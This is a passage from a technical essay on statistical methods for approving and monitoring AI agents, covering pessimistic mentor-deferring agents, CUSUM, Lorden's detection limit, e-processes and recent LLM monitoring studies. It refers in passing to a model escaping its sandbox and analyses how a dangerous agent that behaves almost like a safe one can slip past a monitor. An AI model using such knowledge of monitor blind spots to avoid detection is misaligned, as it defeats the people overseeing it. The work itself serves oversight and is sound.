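Bengio and colleagues list the problems that remain before these results can become a working safeguard. Nobody knows how to limit the overcaution, or how to compute the posteriors efficiently for realistic theories. A neural network that estimates the posteriors will make errors, and an agent might learn to find actions whose danger the network underestimates.

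### An agent that asks first

Designers can also build caution into the agent itself. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, describe an idealised agent that uses Bayes' rule to update its beliefs over many models of its world. The agent collects the most probable models until they cover a fixed share β of the posterior, say 95%. It then scores each plan by its lowest expected reward under any of these models, and follows the plan with the highest score. This is maxmin expected utility, with the set of distributions chosen by posterior probability.

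Such an agent avoids anything new, so it would learn little on its own. Cohen and Hutter give it a mentor, a person or a policy already known to be safe, that can choose actions for it. At each step, the agent samples one model of the world and one model of the mentor from its posterior, then estimates how well the mentor would do in that world. If this estimate exceeds the agent's pessimistic forecast for itself by more than a random margin, the agent defers to the mentor.

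A sufficiently pessimistic agent will provably, with probability as close to 1 as the designer likes, never be the first to cause an event of a given kind. The designer doesn't have to describe the event, only to choose a large enough class of possible events in advance. This is useful for disasters that nobody anticipated, such as the long-running model's escape from its sandbox. However, the guarantee no longer applies once the mentor has caused an event of that kind.

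Cohen and Hutter's theorems partly answer the objection that a sufficiently pessimistic agent will defer for ever. For any fixed β below 1, the probability of deferring tends to zero, and the agent eventually does at least as well as its mentor. But the theorems give no time limit for this, and a higher β keeps more unfavourable models under consideration. Constant deferral may still be acceptable in early systems, because the mentor does the work much as before and the developer loses only the benefit of automation. This argument is reasonable for a first trial in a risky setting, but it weakens as C_F, the loss from a false alarm, grows. A developer whose agent asks for help all day will also be tempted to lower β.

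The larger obstacle is computation. The guarantees assume that the true world is among the agent's models. Cohen and Hutter make that assumption nearly harmless by allowing a class of models broad enough to include every computable world, but no one can calculate a posterior over such a class. A practical agent would need a shorter list, which might leave out the true world.

### What the assessor has to defend

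The methods differ most in how much of a prior somebody has to justify.

| Method | Beliefs the assessor must state before testing |
|---|---|
| Plain count of clean trials | None, but the result is not a probability that the system is safe |
| Bishop and colleagues | Confidence in one failure rate, and a chance of no faults if the claim is to go below that rate |
| Zhao and colleagues | Confidence that the system meets a stricter goal, and a lowest possible failure rate |
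| Salako and Muhammad | Probabilities for several ranges of failure rate, at least three if failures may occur |
| Salako and Zhao | A complete prior for the failure rate, and the probability of correlated results |
| Bengio and colleagues | A complete prior over theories that includes the true one, and for dependent data a floor under its probability |
| Cohen and Hutter | Complete priors over worlds and mentors that include the true ones |

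The two methods designed for AI agents require the most assumptions, because they have to forecast the effects of actions that nobody has tried. The software methods require assumptions that fit in a sentence or two, which a critic can dispute. This is a considerable advantage for a review board, but it makes the result depend heavily on those few assumptions. Raising prior confidence from 10% to 90% cuts the required trials from 51,900 to 7,500, and a developer eager to launch will prefer the lower number.

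To get an honest figure, Zhao and colleagues suggest that the assessor estimate what fraction of similar systems, checked in a similar way, proved as safe as intended over long use, and then lower that estimate because the records may be poor. For vehicles, they place most hope in simple safety subsystems that engineers can verify by conventional means. An AI developer could start by counting how many of its earlier models met their safety goals after release. OpenAI's long-running model would count as a failure.

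## How quickly can a monitor raise an alarm without too many false ones?

A model still needs monitoring after a board approves it, because it will be used with new tasks and tools and its developer will keep updating it. Evidence arrives one action at a time, and after each action the monitor either raises an alarm or waits. It can fail by raising a false alarm or by flagging a real problem too late. The time between the start of a problem and the alarm is called the detection delay. Statisticians have worked out quite precisely how short this delay can be for a given rate of false alarms.

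### Stopping when the evidence is strong enough

Suppose a program reads every action of an AI agent and flags the suspicious ones. It flags 1% of a safe agent's actions and 5.5% of a dangerous agent's, and the flags are independent. A flag has a likelihood ratio of 5.5 and an unflagged action has one of about 0.955. A flag adds 1.70 to the running total of the ratios' logarithms and an unflagged action subtracts 0.047, so about 37 unflagged actions cancel one flag.

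Wald's 1945 sequential probability ratio test adds each action's log-likelihood ratio to a running total until the total reaches an upper or a lower limit. If the overseer wants about a 1% chance of each kind of error, the limits are plus and minus ln 99, or about 4.6. Three flags in close succession take the total past the upper limit, and the overseer treats the agent as dangerous. A run of 99 unflagged actions takes it to the lower limit, and the overseer treats the agent as safe.

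The upper limit works because every record that reaches it is at least 99 times as probable from a dangerous agent as from a safe one. The probabilities of all these records add up to at most 1 under a dangerous agent, so a safe agent has at most a 1/99 chance of reaching the limit. The same argument with the two agents swapped covers the lower limit.

The test takes about 100 actions on average to catch a dangerous agent and about 155 to clear a safe one. A test with the number of actions fixed in advance would need 287 for the same error rates. Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz proved in 1948 that no test with the same error probabilities needs fewer observations on average, whichever hypothesis is true. A Bayesian who assigns a fixed loss to each observation would run the same kind of test, but would set the limits from the prior and the losses instead of from chosen error rates.

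### When the agent changes partway

Wald's test assumes that the agent is either safe or dangerous from the start. Suppose instead that the agent behaves safely for 10,000 actions and then changes, perhaps after an update. If the overseer has kept a running total since the first action, that total has fallen by 0.029 per action on average and stands at about −290. After the change it rises by 0.05 per action, so the total takes about 5,800 actions to get back to zero.

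E. S. Page solved this problem in 1954 with a procedure called CUSUM, for "cumulative sum". It never lets the total fall below zero:

new total = max(0, old total + log likelihood ratio of the latest observation)

The monitor raises an alarm when the total reaches a chosen level, b. An agent cannot build up credit from a long good record to offset later bad behavior. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2021) explains that the total equals the largest log likelihood ratio over all possible times of the change, including the possibility that it has not happened yet.

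With b at 9.2, six flags raise the alarm if no more than 21 unflagged actions fall between them. A lower b catches changes sooner but causes more false alarms. In one simulated run by Xie and colleagues, the average of noisy data moves from 0 to 0.1 at observation 500, a shift too small to see by eye. CUSUM with b = 2 detects the shift 60 observations later, but with b = 1 it would have raised a false alarm at observation 112.

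An older method, the Shewhart chart, uses only the latest observation. With the flagging program, it would raise an alarm at every flag. On average, it would catch a dangerous agent after 18 actions, but it would also stop a safe one every 100 actions.

### Lorden's limit

In 1971 Gary Lorden asked how quickly any monitor could detect a change. He fixed g, the average number of observations before a false alarm, and judged each monitor by its worst expected delay across every possible time of the change and every possible record before it. He needed a standard like this because, as *Change, dependence, and discovery* (2025) points out, no procedure has the smallest average delay for every possible time of the change.

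Lorden showed that, as false alarms become very rare, the smallest achievable delay approaches

ln(g) / D

where D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence of the results after the change from the results before it. D is also the average amount that one observation adds to the total once the change has happened. For the flagging program it is 0.055 × 1.70 − 0.945 × 0.047, or about 0.05. If the overseer accepts one false alarm per 10,000 actions, ln(g) is 9.21 and the expected delay is about 184 actions.

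In the formula, ln(g) is roughly the alarm level needed to keep false alarms that rare, and D is how much closer each observation brings the total to that level. *Beyond boundaries* (2024) describes how Lorden turned this reasoning into a proof by treating CUSUM as a repeatedly restarted, one-sided version of Wald's test. He showed that CUSUM reaches the limit for large g, and in 1986 George Moustakides proved that it is exactly optimal by Lorden's standard for every g.

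| Information per observation, D | Delay if g = 100 | Delay if g = 10,000 | Delay if g = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 921 | 1,842 | 2,763 |
| 0.05 | 92 | 184 | 276 |
| 0.5 | 9 | 18 | 28 |

Making false alarms 100 times rarer adds only 92 actions to the delay when D is 0.05, while halving D doubles the delay. An overseer who wants faster alarms should therefore improve its detector before debating the alarm level, although how many false alarms it can tolerate still depends on their consequences.

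The limit is a first approximation, and it can be far too pessimistic when the evidence is weak. *Real-time financial surveillance via quickest change-point detection methods* (2015) sets its alarms using the guarantee that a level of b gives an average of at least eᵇ observations before a false alarm. For the flagging program, a level of 9.21 guarantees an average of at least 10,000 actions before a false alarm, but the actual average is about 600,000. An overseer who uses simulation to set the level for one false alarm per 10,000 actions can lower it to about 5, which reduces the delay to about 95.

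Unlike CUSUM, a Bayesian monitor requires an assumption about when a change is likely. In the version that Albert Shiryaev solved in 1963, the overseer assumes a constant chance of change at each step and raises the alarm once the posterior probability that the change has happened is high enough. If that assumption is right, Shiryaev's rule has the smallest average delay for its probability of a false alarm. CUSUM suits an overseer who cannot defend a figure for the chance of change, for example because nobody knows how often an update makes an agent dangerous.

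### Why tempering changes nothing

An overseer who distrusts its likelihood ratios might temper them here too, by multiplying every log likelihood ratio by a constant such as 0.18. This multiplies the CUSUM total by 0.18 at every step, because resetting negative totals to zero works the same way on any scale. A tempered monitor with an alarm level of 1.66 therefore raises the alarm at the same moment as an ordinary monitor with a level of 9.21, on every possible record. So tempering makes no difference once the overseer has set both monitors to the same false-alarm rate.

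If the overseer tempers but leaves the level at 9.21, the effect is the same as raising the level to 51 without tempering. Safe agents would then almost never cause an alarm, but the delay would grow from 184 actions to more than 1,000. It would be simpler to raise the level directly. Tempering did matter in the board's one-off decision because the costs fixed the threshold, so the board could not adjust it to suit the tempered probability.

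*Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (Itkin, 2026) proves a more general result for monitors that add up any score, such as a neural network's output. When observations are independent and false alarms are rare, the delay depends on the shape of the score, not its scale. Only the log likelihood ratio, up to rescaling and shifting, reaches Lorden's limit.

Clipping does alter the shape, because it reduces the weight of severe violations relative to minor ones. In the earlier example of graded violations, a minor violation had a likelihood ratio of 5 and a severe one had 500, which clipping cut to 12. With the alarm level at 9.21, six minor violations in quick succession raise the alarm with or without clipping, but clipping increases the number of severe ones needed from two to four. A severe violation would still count nearly four times as much as a minor one under tempering, but it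 counts only about one and a half times as much under clipping.

### When the rates are uncertain

The overseer may know the flag rates only roughly. *Minimax Robust Quickest Change Detection* (Unnikrishnan, Veeravalli and Meyn, 2009) lets the results before the change follow any distribution in one set and the results after it any distribution in another. It looks for the monitor with the smallest worst-case delay among those that keep false alarms rare for every distribution in the first set. Under certain conditions, this monitor is ordinary CUSUM run on the least favourable pair of distributions, as in Huber's test. Huber's contamination model can meet these conditions, and CUSUM then adds up clipped ratios.

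Suppose the overseer knows only that the program flags at most 2% of a safe agent's actions and at least 5.5% of a dangerous one's. The least favourable pair of rates is then 2% and 5.5%. If the true rates are 1% and 5.5%, the robust monitor takes about 433 actions to detect the change, compared with 184 for a monitor designed for those rates.

Unnikrishnan and colleagues call this loss the "cost of robustness". It is worth accepting if the safe rate could be 2%, because at that rate a monitor built for 1% would raise a false alarm about once in 5,000 actions instead of once in 600,000. But it is easier to measure the safe rate by running the program on agents known to be safe.

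### Looking as often as one likes

Many overseers would use a p-value instead of CUSUM or Wald's test. They would collect results, compute the probability of results at least this extreme if the system is safe, and raise an alarm when it falls below 5%. This gives a 5% chance of a false alarm if they look once, at a sample size fixed in advance. Each extra look increases that chance. Patra and Jha (2026), in *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees*, simulated studies of an effect that did not exist and looked at each one 100 times. The 5% rule falsely detected an effect in 37.6% of them. An overseer who keeps looking indefinitely will raise a false alarm with probability 1.

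An e-process avoids this problem. It is easiest to understand as a bet against the claim that the system is safe. The bettor starts with 1 unit of money. Before each action, a bookmaker offers odds that would be fair for a safe agent, paying 100 times the stake on a flag and 1/0.99 times the stake on no flag. A bettor who suspects the agent puts 5.5% of the money on a flag and 94.5% on no flag. A flag then multiplies the money by 5.5, and an unflagged action multiplies it by 0.955. These are the likelihood ratios again, so the bettor's money equals the running product that Wald's test uses.

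If the agent is safe, the money does not grow on average, since 0.01 × 5.5 + 0.99 × 0.955 ≈ 1. The chance that it ever reaches 100 is at most 1%. To see why, suppose the bettor stops on reaching 100. If that happened with probability q, the average final amount would be at least 100q, but in a fair game it cannot exceed the 1 unit the bettor started with. In general, the chance of ever reaching 1/α is at most α. This is Ville's inequality, which Jean Ville published in 1939.

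An e-process is a running quantity that is never negative. Under every distribution that counts as safe, its expected value is at most 1 whenever the overseer stops. The overseer can check it after every action, stop for any reason, or carry on after a disappointing result. The e-process that Patra and Jha tried gave false positives in 2.2% of their simulated studies.

The overseer can bet on several rates at once instead of only 5.5%. Suppose the overseer thinks that a dangerous agent's flag rate might be 3%, 5.5% or 20%, and splits the money equally among three bettors, one for each rate. Their combined money is still an e-process, because a sum of fair bets is fair. It is also a Bayes factor, the average probability of the record under the three rates divided by its probability under the safe rate. So a Bayes factor against a fully specified hypothesis is an e-process, whatever prior the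 overseer puts on the alternatives. If 5.5% is right, the combined money is always at least a third of what the 5.5% bettor would have had if given all of it at the start, so splitting the money delays the alarm by at most about 22 actions on average.

Bayesians and users of e-processes can therefore agree on how strong the evidence is and disagree only about when to act on it. A Bayes factor of 100 would trigger an alarm at the 1% level. A Bayesian who started with a 0.1% probability of danger would raise that probability to about 9% and compare it with the threshold for action. The 1% limit on false alarms holds whether or not 0.1% was a reasonable prior.

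If "safe" covers many distributions instead of one fully specified distribution, and the overseer averages over them with a prior, the Bayes factor limits false alarms only on average over that prior. A particular safe agent might set off the alarm much more often. In simple cases, the overseer can avoid this by testing against the boundary of what counts as safe. For example, if "safe" means a flag rate of at most 1%, the overseer can bet against exactly 1%, because the bet loses money on average at any lower rate.

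An e-process that starts when the agent starts has the same weakness as Wald's test. After 10,000 safe actions, the bettor has lost almost all the money. The usual fix is to reserve part of the money for bettors who start later. Even then, Ville's inequality limits the chance of a false alarm over the agent's whole lifetime, which is stricter than CUSUM's guarantee on the average time between false alarms.

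### What a wrong guess about danger costs

The guarantee against false alarms requires a correct description of safe behaviour. It still holds if the description of dangerous behaviour is wrong, since that description affects only how soon the alarm comes. The table gives the approximate delay for CUSUM at a level of 9.21 when the overseer assumes that a dangerous agent's flag rate is 5.5%.

| True flag rate of the dangerous agent | Delay with the assumed 5.5% | Delay if the overseer had known the rate |
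|---|---|---|
| 20% | 30 | 21 |
| 5.5% | 184 | 184 |
| 3% | 1,500 | 700 |
| 2% | No useful limit | 2,350 |

In the last row the total falls on average even though the agent is dangerous, because the occasional extra flags add less than the quiet actions subtract. This happens for any true rate below about 2.7%. CUSUM would then raise an alarm only after a chance run of flags, and an e-process might never raise one, even though it is "valid at any time". A silent monitor is therefore weak evidence of safety unless its designers allowed for subtle misbehaviour.

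### Estimated likelihood ratios in practice

Overseers of language models rarely know either set of probabilities and have to estimate them from past runs. In *E-valuator*, Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues (2026) tested how this estimation affects the guarantee. In their setting, a verifier (a second model) scores each step of an agent's work, and the monitor has to stop runs that will end in a wrong answer. A false alarm means stopping a run that would have succeeded. The researchers trained simple classifiers to estimate the likelihood ratio of the scores so far. They then set the alarm threshold using the highest ratio reached by each run in a separate group of successful runs.

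They used six sets of mathematics and general questions, three agents, and four simpler monitors for comparison. The results below are for the HotpotQA question set, with false alarms limited to 40%.

| Monitor | Failing runs stopped | Successful runs stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Verifier's score, used as a probability | 84% | 60% |
| Estimated ratio with a variant of Ville's threshold | 84% | 41% |
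| Verifier's score with a threshold set from successful runs | 36% | 12% |
| E-valuator | 78% | 31% |

E-valuator stayed within its limit on all six sets. The variant of Ville's threshold exceeded its limit on several of them, probably because an estimated ratio is not exactly a fair bet. Recalibrating the verifier's scores did not help, and Sadhuka and colleagues show why with a small example. Suppose 99% of runs have a 0.5% chance of success, the other 1% have a 50% chance, and the verifier reports these figures exactly. A monitor that stops every run with less than a 1% chance of success will stop about half of the runs that would have succeeded, because about half of the successes come from the larger group.

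A limit of 40% is much looser than an overseer would want, and stricter limits need more data. Under the paper's formula and its way of dividing the permitted error, E-valuator can set a threshold for a 40% limit from 8 successful runs, but needs at least 765 for a 1% limit. With fewer, it never raises an alarm.

In *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026) asked whether sequential methods are worth the added complexity. Their monitor raises an alarm the first time the verifier's score falls below a single threshold, which they set from labelled runs. They compared it with two versions of E-valuator on mathematics problems, harmful answers to single requests, and conversations in which people tried to provoke an AI model into harmful replies.

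The simple monitor caught about as many bad runs and raised its alarms earlier. On mathematics, it stopped wrong solutions about halfway through. False alarms stayed within their limits except with E-valuator using Ville's plain threshold, which exceeded limits of 5% and 10% on solutions by Mistral-7B, a small model that solved only 26% of the problems. This agrees with what Sadhuka and colleagues found about estimated ratios.

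A rule that uses only the latest score can match one designed to gather evidence as fast as possible, because each score already reflects everything the verifier has read so far, so earlier scores add less. The quality of the verifier mattered more than the choice of rule. When Schirmer and colleagues replaced the verifier's scores with the model's own confidence in its words, the share of wrong solutions caught at a false-alarm limit of about 30% fell from over 90% to around 50%.

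Schirmer and colleagues also set the threshold to limit missed detections instead of false alarms, which is often more important for oversight. The limit held on the mathematics problems, but strict limits led to a high rate of false alarms, especially for Claude Haiku 4.5, which solved 90% of the problems. Sadhuka and colleagues mention that swapping the two hypotheses in a sequential test could also limit misses, but they did not try it. Either way, the overseer needs labelled examples of the failure. To limit misses to 1% on average, even the more lenient of Schirmer and colleagues' two methods needs at least 99 unsafe runs. A developer can easily collect that many wrong answers to mathematics problems, but probably not that many attempts to escape from a sandbox.

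### How many words slip out before the alarm?

Itkin measured delay by treating the start of a hallucination, a passage that the model has made up, as the moment of change and counting the tokens (words or parts of words) from there to the alarm. He used 2,700 answers from the RAGTruth collection, and human readers had marked hallucinations in 943 of them. He set every monitor to average 100 tokens between false alarms.

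From 33 measurements on each token, Itkin estimates D at about 3.5, which gives a Lorden limit of 1.3 tokens. The best monitor, a CUSUM on scores from a recurrent neural network, took 11.5 tokens to raise an alarm. Of the classifiers that judged each token separately, a linear one took 30.8 tokens and a nonlinear one took 17.9. A CUSUM that assumed bell-shaped measurements took about 41 because its likelihood was wrong. Most of the best monitor's advantage came from scoring each token better, and a smaller part came from accumulating scores across tokens.

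Those delays count only the hallucinations that the monitors caught, and the best monitor caught 24%. If each miss counts as a delay until the end of the answer, the average delay rises to between 56 and 66 tokens. The allowed false-alarm rate was also high. Answers are about 120 tokens long, so one false alarm per 100 tokens means roughly one in every clean answer.

A real detector can be much slower than the theoretical limit, as the gap between 1.3 and 11.5 tokens shows. Itkin finds that the network's score captures only 0.78 of the estimated 3.5 units of information per token. Rescaling the score left this figure unchanged, as his theorem implies, and the best reshaping raised it by 12%. Training on an additional measurement made no difference he could distinguish from chance.

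### Learning only from healthy runs

Examples of failure are scarce, so the monitor in *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (Dubey, 2026) learns only from healthy runs. It predicts what an agent's next step will look like, including its wording, tool use and timing, and feeds the prediction errors into CUSUM. Dubey set the alarm level using other healthy runs, but this rule has no formal guarantee. He tested the monitor on 2,823 runs and deliberately introduced most of the failures, such as endless loops and corrupted tool results.

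The monitor detected many of these failures when calibrated on the same system. When calibrated on one model and used on another for the same task, it ranked runs no better than chance and raised false alarms on 75% of the healthy ones. It worked again after recalibration. In a set of runs where failures arose naturally, it raised false alarms on 36% of the healthy runs, even though the calibration runs had used the same randomness setting.

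Simple checks did better than the statistical monitor where they applied. One program recomputed the agent's reported total from the tool results the agent had received. It caught 60% of failures, with no false alarms in 63 healthy runs. Adding a second check, that the agent had made every required call, raised the share of failures caught to 96%. On the same data, the statistical monitor caught 54% of failures and raised false alarms on 17% of healthy runs.

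Dubey wrote the checks after studying these failures, so he repeated the test on new tasks. Together, the two checks caught 93% of failures, again with no false alarms, this time in 64 healthy runs. With that many runs, we can be 95% confident that the false-alarm rate is below about 4.6%. Checks like these work only when a task has a rule that a program can verify, and they would not detect an unfamiliar kind of harm.

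### Auditors who choose each test after the last

Auditors usually follow up whatever looks suspicious, which breaks the assumptions of ordinary tests. Kaur objected that a hundred probes chosen this way amount to one independent trial. An e-process can handle this kind of follow-up, because a bettor may use everything seen so far to choose the next bet. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026) build an audit on this idea in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*.

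The auditor bets against the claim that the system reaches a required accuracy on every group of questions that makes up at least 5% of its use. Before each test, the auditor picks a group that might fail, and a wrong answer increases the auditor's money. When the money reaches 20 times its starting amount, the auditor can declare that the system has a weak spot, with at most a 5% chance of a false alarm. Ville's threshold is valid here without adjustment because the required accuracy fixes the odds, so the auditor doesn't have to estimate how a good system behaves.

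Zhou and colleagues ran 100 simulated audits in each of several settings, with up to 250 graded answers per audit. They used science questions and gave the simulated system a weakness in chemistry. No method reported a weakness that wasn't there. Auditors who chose their tests as they went found real weaknesses much more often than auditors with a fixed plan. An auditor who knew where to look needed 15 to 25 answers when the weakness was large.

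Another audit tested a real system that extracts social information from clinical notes. The system agreed with human readers 88% of the time overall, but only 58% of the time in its worst category, below the required 83%. By Lorden's arithmetic, an auditor who bet on that category from the start would need about 17 answers on average to raise an alarm. The automated auditor learned to concentrate on the weak categories without having them specified in advance.

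Clearing a system is much harder. Zhou and colleagues reverse the bet and test the claim that this auditor will eventually find a weak spot. Rejecting that claim means the system has passed this auditor's tests. Auditors with fixed plans often passed systems that did have a weakness. The statistics were still correct each time, because those auditors would not have found the weakness. So the method supports Kaur's objection when an audit finds nothing, but it also shows that an adaptive search can provide good evidence of a fault.

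### What the guarantees need

| Trial | Did false alarms stay within the limit? | Data needed in advance |
|---|---|---|
| Sadhuka and colleagues | Yes with a threshold set from successful runs, not always with the variant of Ville's threshold | A few hundred runs with known outcomes |
| Schirmer and colleagues | Yes for the single threshold | Labelled runs like those in use, including unsafe ones if the limit is on misses |
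| Itkin | No formal limit, since he matched the rates by experiment | Human labels for individual tokens |
| Dubey | No formal limit, and false alarms were common on unfamiliar runs | Healthy runs from the exact system in use |
| Zhou and colleagues | Yes | None, but someone must grade every answer correctly |

Some of the guarantees in the table rest on past runs, and these hold only if the past runs resemble the ones in use. Xie (2026), in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, argues that this assumption is hard to justify for deployed models, because users adapt to earlier answers, sources of information change and developers release updates. Xie recommends also monitoring for such changes and suspending the old guarantees when an alarm suggests that one has occurred. This kind of mismatch caused the false alarms on 75% of healthy runs in Dubey's trial. An overseer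 should therefore discard the old calibration after a model update and collect new runs. At a 1% limit, E-valuator needs at least 765 new successes before it can raise any alarm.

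## When do wrong probabilities cost more than slow alarms?

A monitor can keep false alarms below any limit the overseer chooses. Factories have long chosen this limit by cost. *A Multi-objective Economic Statistical Design of the CUSUM chart* (2024) extends the most widely used cost model, which Lorenzen and Vance published in 1986. The model counts the costs of running a faulty process, searching for faults that aren't there, making repairs and taking samples. *Economic Design of Memory-Type Control Charts* (2017) argues that Lorenzen and Vance's formula is wrong for charts that, like CUSUM, carry over information from earlier samples. An overseer of AI agents can start with a much simpler model.

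### One price for both errors

Suppose each false alarm costs c, a problem begins with probability q at each observation, and an undetected problem does harm h per observation. If false alarms come once in g observations on average, the delay is about ln(g)/D, where D is the information per observation. The average loss per observation is then roughly

c/g + q × h × ln(g)/D

Raising g makes the first term smaller and the second larger. The sum is least where its derivative, −c/g² + qh/(Dg), is zero, which gives

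g = cD/(qh)

With c = 1, D = 0.05, q = 0.0001 and h = 0.1, the best g is 5,000 and the delay is about 170 observations. The loss is 0.0019 per observation, and only 0.0002 of that comes from false alarms. Problems begin once in 10,000 observations, so the overseer should expect two false alarms for every real problem. This ratio equals h/(cD), so it doesn't depend on how common problems are.

An overseer can do better by using simulation to set the alarm level. With the level set this way, the program that flags 1% of a safe agent's actions and 5.5% of a dangerous agent's had a delay of about 95 actions at one false alarm per 10,000 actions. With the losses assumed here, the average loss is about 0.00105 per action.

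A Bayesian can also combine false alarms and delay in one loss. In *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection*, Halme and Koivunen (2026) describe Shiryaev's rule as minimising the probability of a false alarm plus the average delay multiplied by a weight. In a numerical example from *Delay-Penalty Comparison for Sequential Testing and Quickest Detection in State-Dependent Diffusion Models* (2026), weighting delay ten times as heavily makes the rule raise the alarm when the probability of a change reaches 1% instead of 17%. At the 1% threshold nearly every alarm is false, but the overseer should still act on each one.

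Suppose the overseer sets the alarm level for g = 5,000, but one of its beliefs is wrong. The last column shows the loss it would have had if it had known the truth and chosen the best level.

| What is true | Observations per false alarm | Delay | Loss per observation | Loss at the best level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything is as believed | 5,000 | 170 | 0.0019 | 0.0019 |
| Evidence is half as informative | 5,000 | 341 | 0.0036 | 0.0035 |
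| False alarms are ten times as frequent | 500 | 170 | 0.0037 | 0.0024 |

Each mistake nearly doubles the loss, but the remedies differ. If the evidence is weak, moving the alarm level hardly helps, and the overseer needs a better detector. If false alarms are too frequent, raising the alarm level recovers most of the loss. The overseer will also notice frequent false alarms sooner, because 5,000 observations will produce roughly ten instead of one. The overseer can notice weak evidence only after real problems, which are rare, and only if someone works out when each one began.

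Better evidence usually costs more to collect. *Robust Quickest Change Detection with Cost-Efficient Experiment Design and Unknown Post-Change Model* (Lubenia and Banerjee, 2026) studies an overseer with several tests and a limit on how often it can run each. The method starts with the test that is most informative in the worst case and moves to a cheaper one when the running total of evidence for a change falls below zero. If the total keeps falling, it stops testing for a while. As false alarms become very rare, no method within the same limits has a noticeably shorter worst-case delay. Ranking tests by their worst case can put an audio sensor ahead of a video sensor that is usually better, if the hardest intruder to see is almost invisible but the hardest to hear is still audible.

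### When the total moves the wrong way

Halving D only doubles the delay. A worse description of danger can stop the alarm from coming at all, except by luck. Wu and Yang (2016), in *Quickest Change Detection with Mismatched Post-Change Models*, show that after a change each observation adds, on average,

D(true danger ‖ safe) − D(true danger ‖ assumed danger)

to the CUSUM total. The delay is roughly the alarm level divided by this difference. In their simulations the correlation between two measurements jumps from 0 to 0.5. By the formula, a monitor that assumes a jump to 0.4 takes about 7% longer than one that knows the truth, and a monitor that assumes 0.3 takes 27% longer.

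Those errors are mild, but the difference turns negative when the dangerous behaviour resembles safe behaviour more closely than it resembles the danger the overseer imagined. *Misspecified and Asymptotically Minimax Robust Quickest Change Diagnosis* (2020) states the same condition. For example, if the monitor expects a dangerous agent to draw flags on 5.5% of its actions but the agent draws them on only 2%, the total falls by an average of about 0.011 per action.

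The average delay is then finite, because CUSUM's running total resets at zero. Wu and Yang conclude that the delay is infinite, which would be right if the total could fall forever. With the level set for g = 5,000, a chance run of flags raises the alarm after about 4,000 actions, and the harm per problem is about 400 units instead of 17.

Raising the alarm level enough to make false alarms 100 times rarer would add only 92 actions to the delay if the monitor's assumptions were right. But for the agent with the 2% flag rate, it lengthens the delay from about 4,000 actions to about 20,000.

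*Robust Score-Based Quickest Change Detection* (2024) also illustrates the opposite fault, in which the total climbs before anything has changed. The flagging program would have this fault if safe agents drew flags on more than about 2.7% of their actions. The overseer would then need a very high alarm level to keep false alarms rare, but would at least notice the mistake from the stream of false alarms.

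### Is the protection worth its price?

The overseer could add a safeguard that doesn't rely on the flags. Suppose it fully reviews the agent every 1,000 actions, each review costs 1 unit, and a review always finds any problem present. Problems arise 10,000 actions apart on average, and the reviews cost 10 units over that period.

If the dangerous agent draws flags at the expected rate, the reviews add little. If its flag rate is 2%, the reviews cut the average delay from about 4,000 actions to at most 500. This saves 350 units, or 340 after subtracting the 10 units the reviews use.

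In general, suppose a robust rule costs a more than the ordinary rule when the overseer's description is right and saves b when it is wrong. If ε is the probability that the description is wrong, the robust rule has the lower expected cost when

εb > (1 − ε)a, which rearranges to ε > a/(a + b)

The reviews are worth paying for if the probability that the flag rate is 2% is above 10/350, or about 3%. An overseer who puts that probability at 10% should pay for them.

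The fraction has the same form as the review board's threshold for holding a model, so a Bayesian can also choose between an ordinary and a robust rule by expected loss. The overseer only has to judge whether its chance of error is above 3%, and few people with a new detector could honestly put it lower. One could object that an overseer who distrusts its probabilities shouldn't assign one to its own error, but this judgment doesn't require an exact figure.

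The rule can also favor the ordinary CUSUM over the robust one. The robust CUSUM, which allowed for a safe flag rate of 2% instead of 1%, took 433 actions to catch a dangerous agent, against 184 for the ordinary one. The extra 249 actions add about 25 units of harm per problem. If the safe rate really is 2%, the robust monitor prevents about two false alarms per 10,000 actions, worth 2 units, but it is still slower. That makes b negative, so the robust monitor isn't justified however likely the error is. It becomes worthwhile only if a false alarm does more than about 12 units of harm, perhaps because every alarm shuts down a large service.

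So an overseer has to decide which error it wants to avoid before it can calculate b. The regular reviews reduce the risk of missing a dangerous agent that looks nearly safe, while the robust CUSUM guards against false alarms about safe agents that look slightly dangerous. Both methods can be called robust, so that label doesn't help the overseer choose between them.

### Harm that grows or cannot be undone

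So far each undetected action has done the same harm. Some problems grow, as when an intruder uses one stolen password to obtain others. Halme and Koivunen describe a result by Vincent Poor for harm that compounds by a factor β at each observation. The total harm after a delay of n observations is then proportional to

(βⁿ − 1)/(β − 1)

If the harm per action starts at 0.1 units and grows by 2% with each action, a delay of 170 actions causes about 140 units of harm, compared with 17 if the harm per action stays constant. If the evidence is half as informative as believed, the delay rises to 341 actions. Total harm then doubles if the harm per action is constant, but grows about 30-fold, to more than 4,000 units, if it rises by 2% per action.

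Poor proved that the best monitor for harm that grows by a factor of β with each action is CUSUM with ln β added at every observation. For 2% growth, this adds about 0.020 per action. A safe agent's total still falls on average, by 0.009 per action instead of 0.029, but the total now rises for the dangerous agent with the 2% flag rate, which ordinary CUSUM caught only by luck. The addition also causes more false alarms unless the overseer raises the alarm level. If harm grows by 3% per action, the addition slightly exceeds a safe agent's average fall, so the monitor will do little more than sound alarms regularly, even when nothing is wrong.

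Irreversible harm also lowers the break-even point. Suppose an agent that operates undetected for more than 1,000 actions causes a permanent loss of 10,000 units, such as by leaking data that nobody can recall. At a 2% flag rate, about 78% of dangerous agents would go undetected that long without the reviews, and none would with them. The reviews then save a further 7,800 units, and the break-even chance of error drops from 3% to about 1 in 800.

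This favours a robust rule only if the rule is faster when the description is wrong. If a rule is robust because it waits for more evidence while the agent runs, growing harm raises a and counts against the rule. A false alarm can also have irreversible effects. If responding to one means deleting weeks of an agent's work, c is larger, and the best g rises in proportion.

### Slow approval and slow alarm

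The same cautious update can make one decision safer and another more dangerous. When the review board tempered its evidence with an exponent of 0.18, it needed 20 clean passes instead of 4 to approve the model. Nobody was using the model during the extra tests, so a dangerous model could do no harm outside them, but the benefit of using a safe one was lost.

Tempering a monitor's evidence in the same way, without lowering its alarm level, lengthens the delay before an alarm from 170 actions to about 950. A dangerous agent does about 78 units of harm during the extra delay. Waiting is safe only if the system is switched off in the meantime. Compounding or irreversible harm therefore strengthens the case for slow approval but weakens the case for slow alarms.

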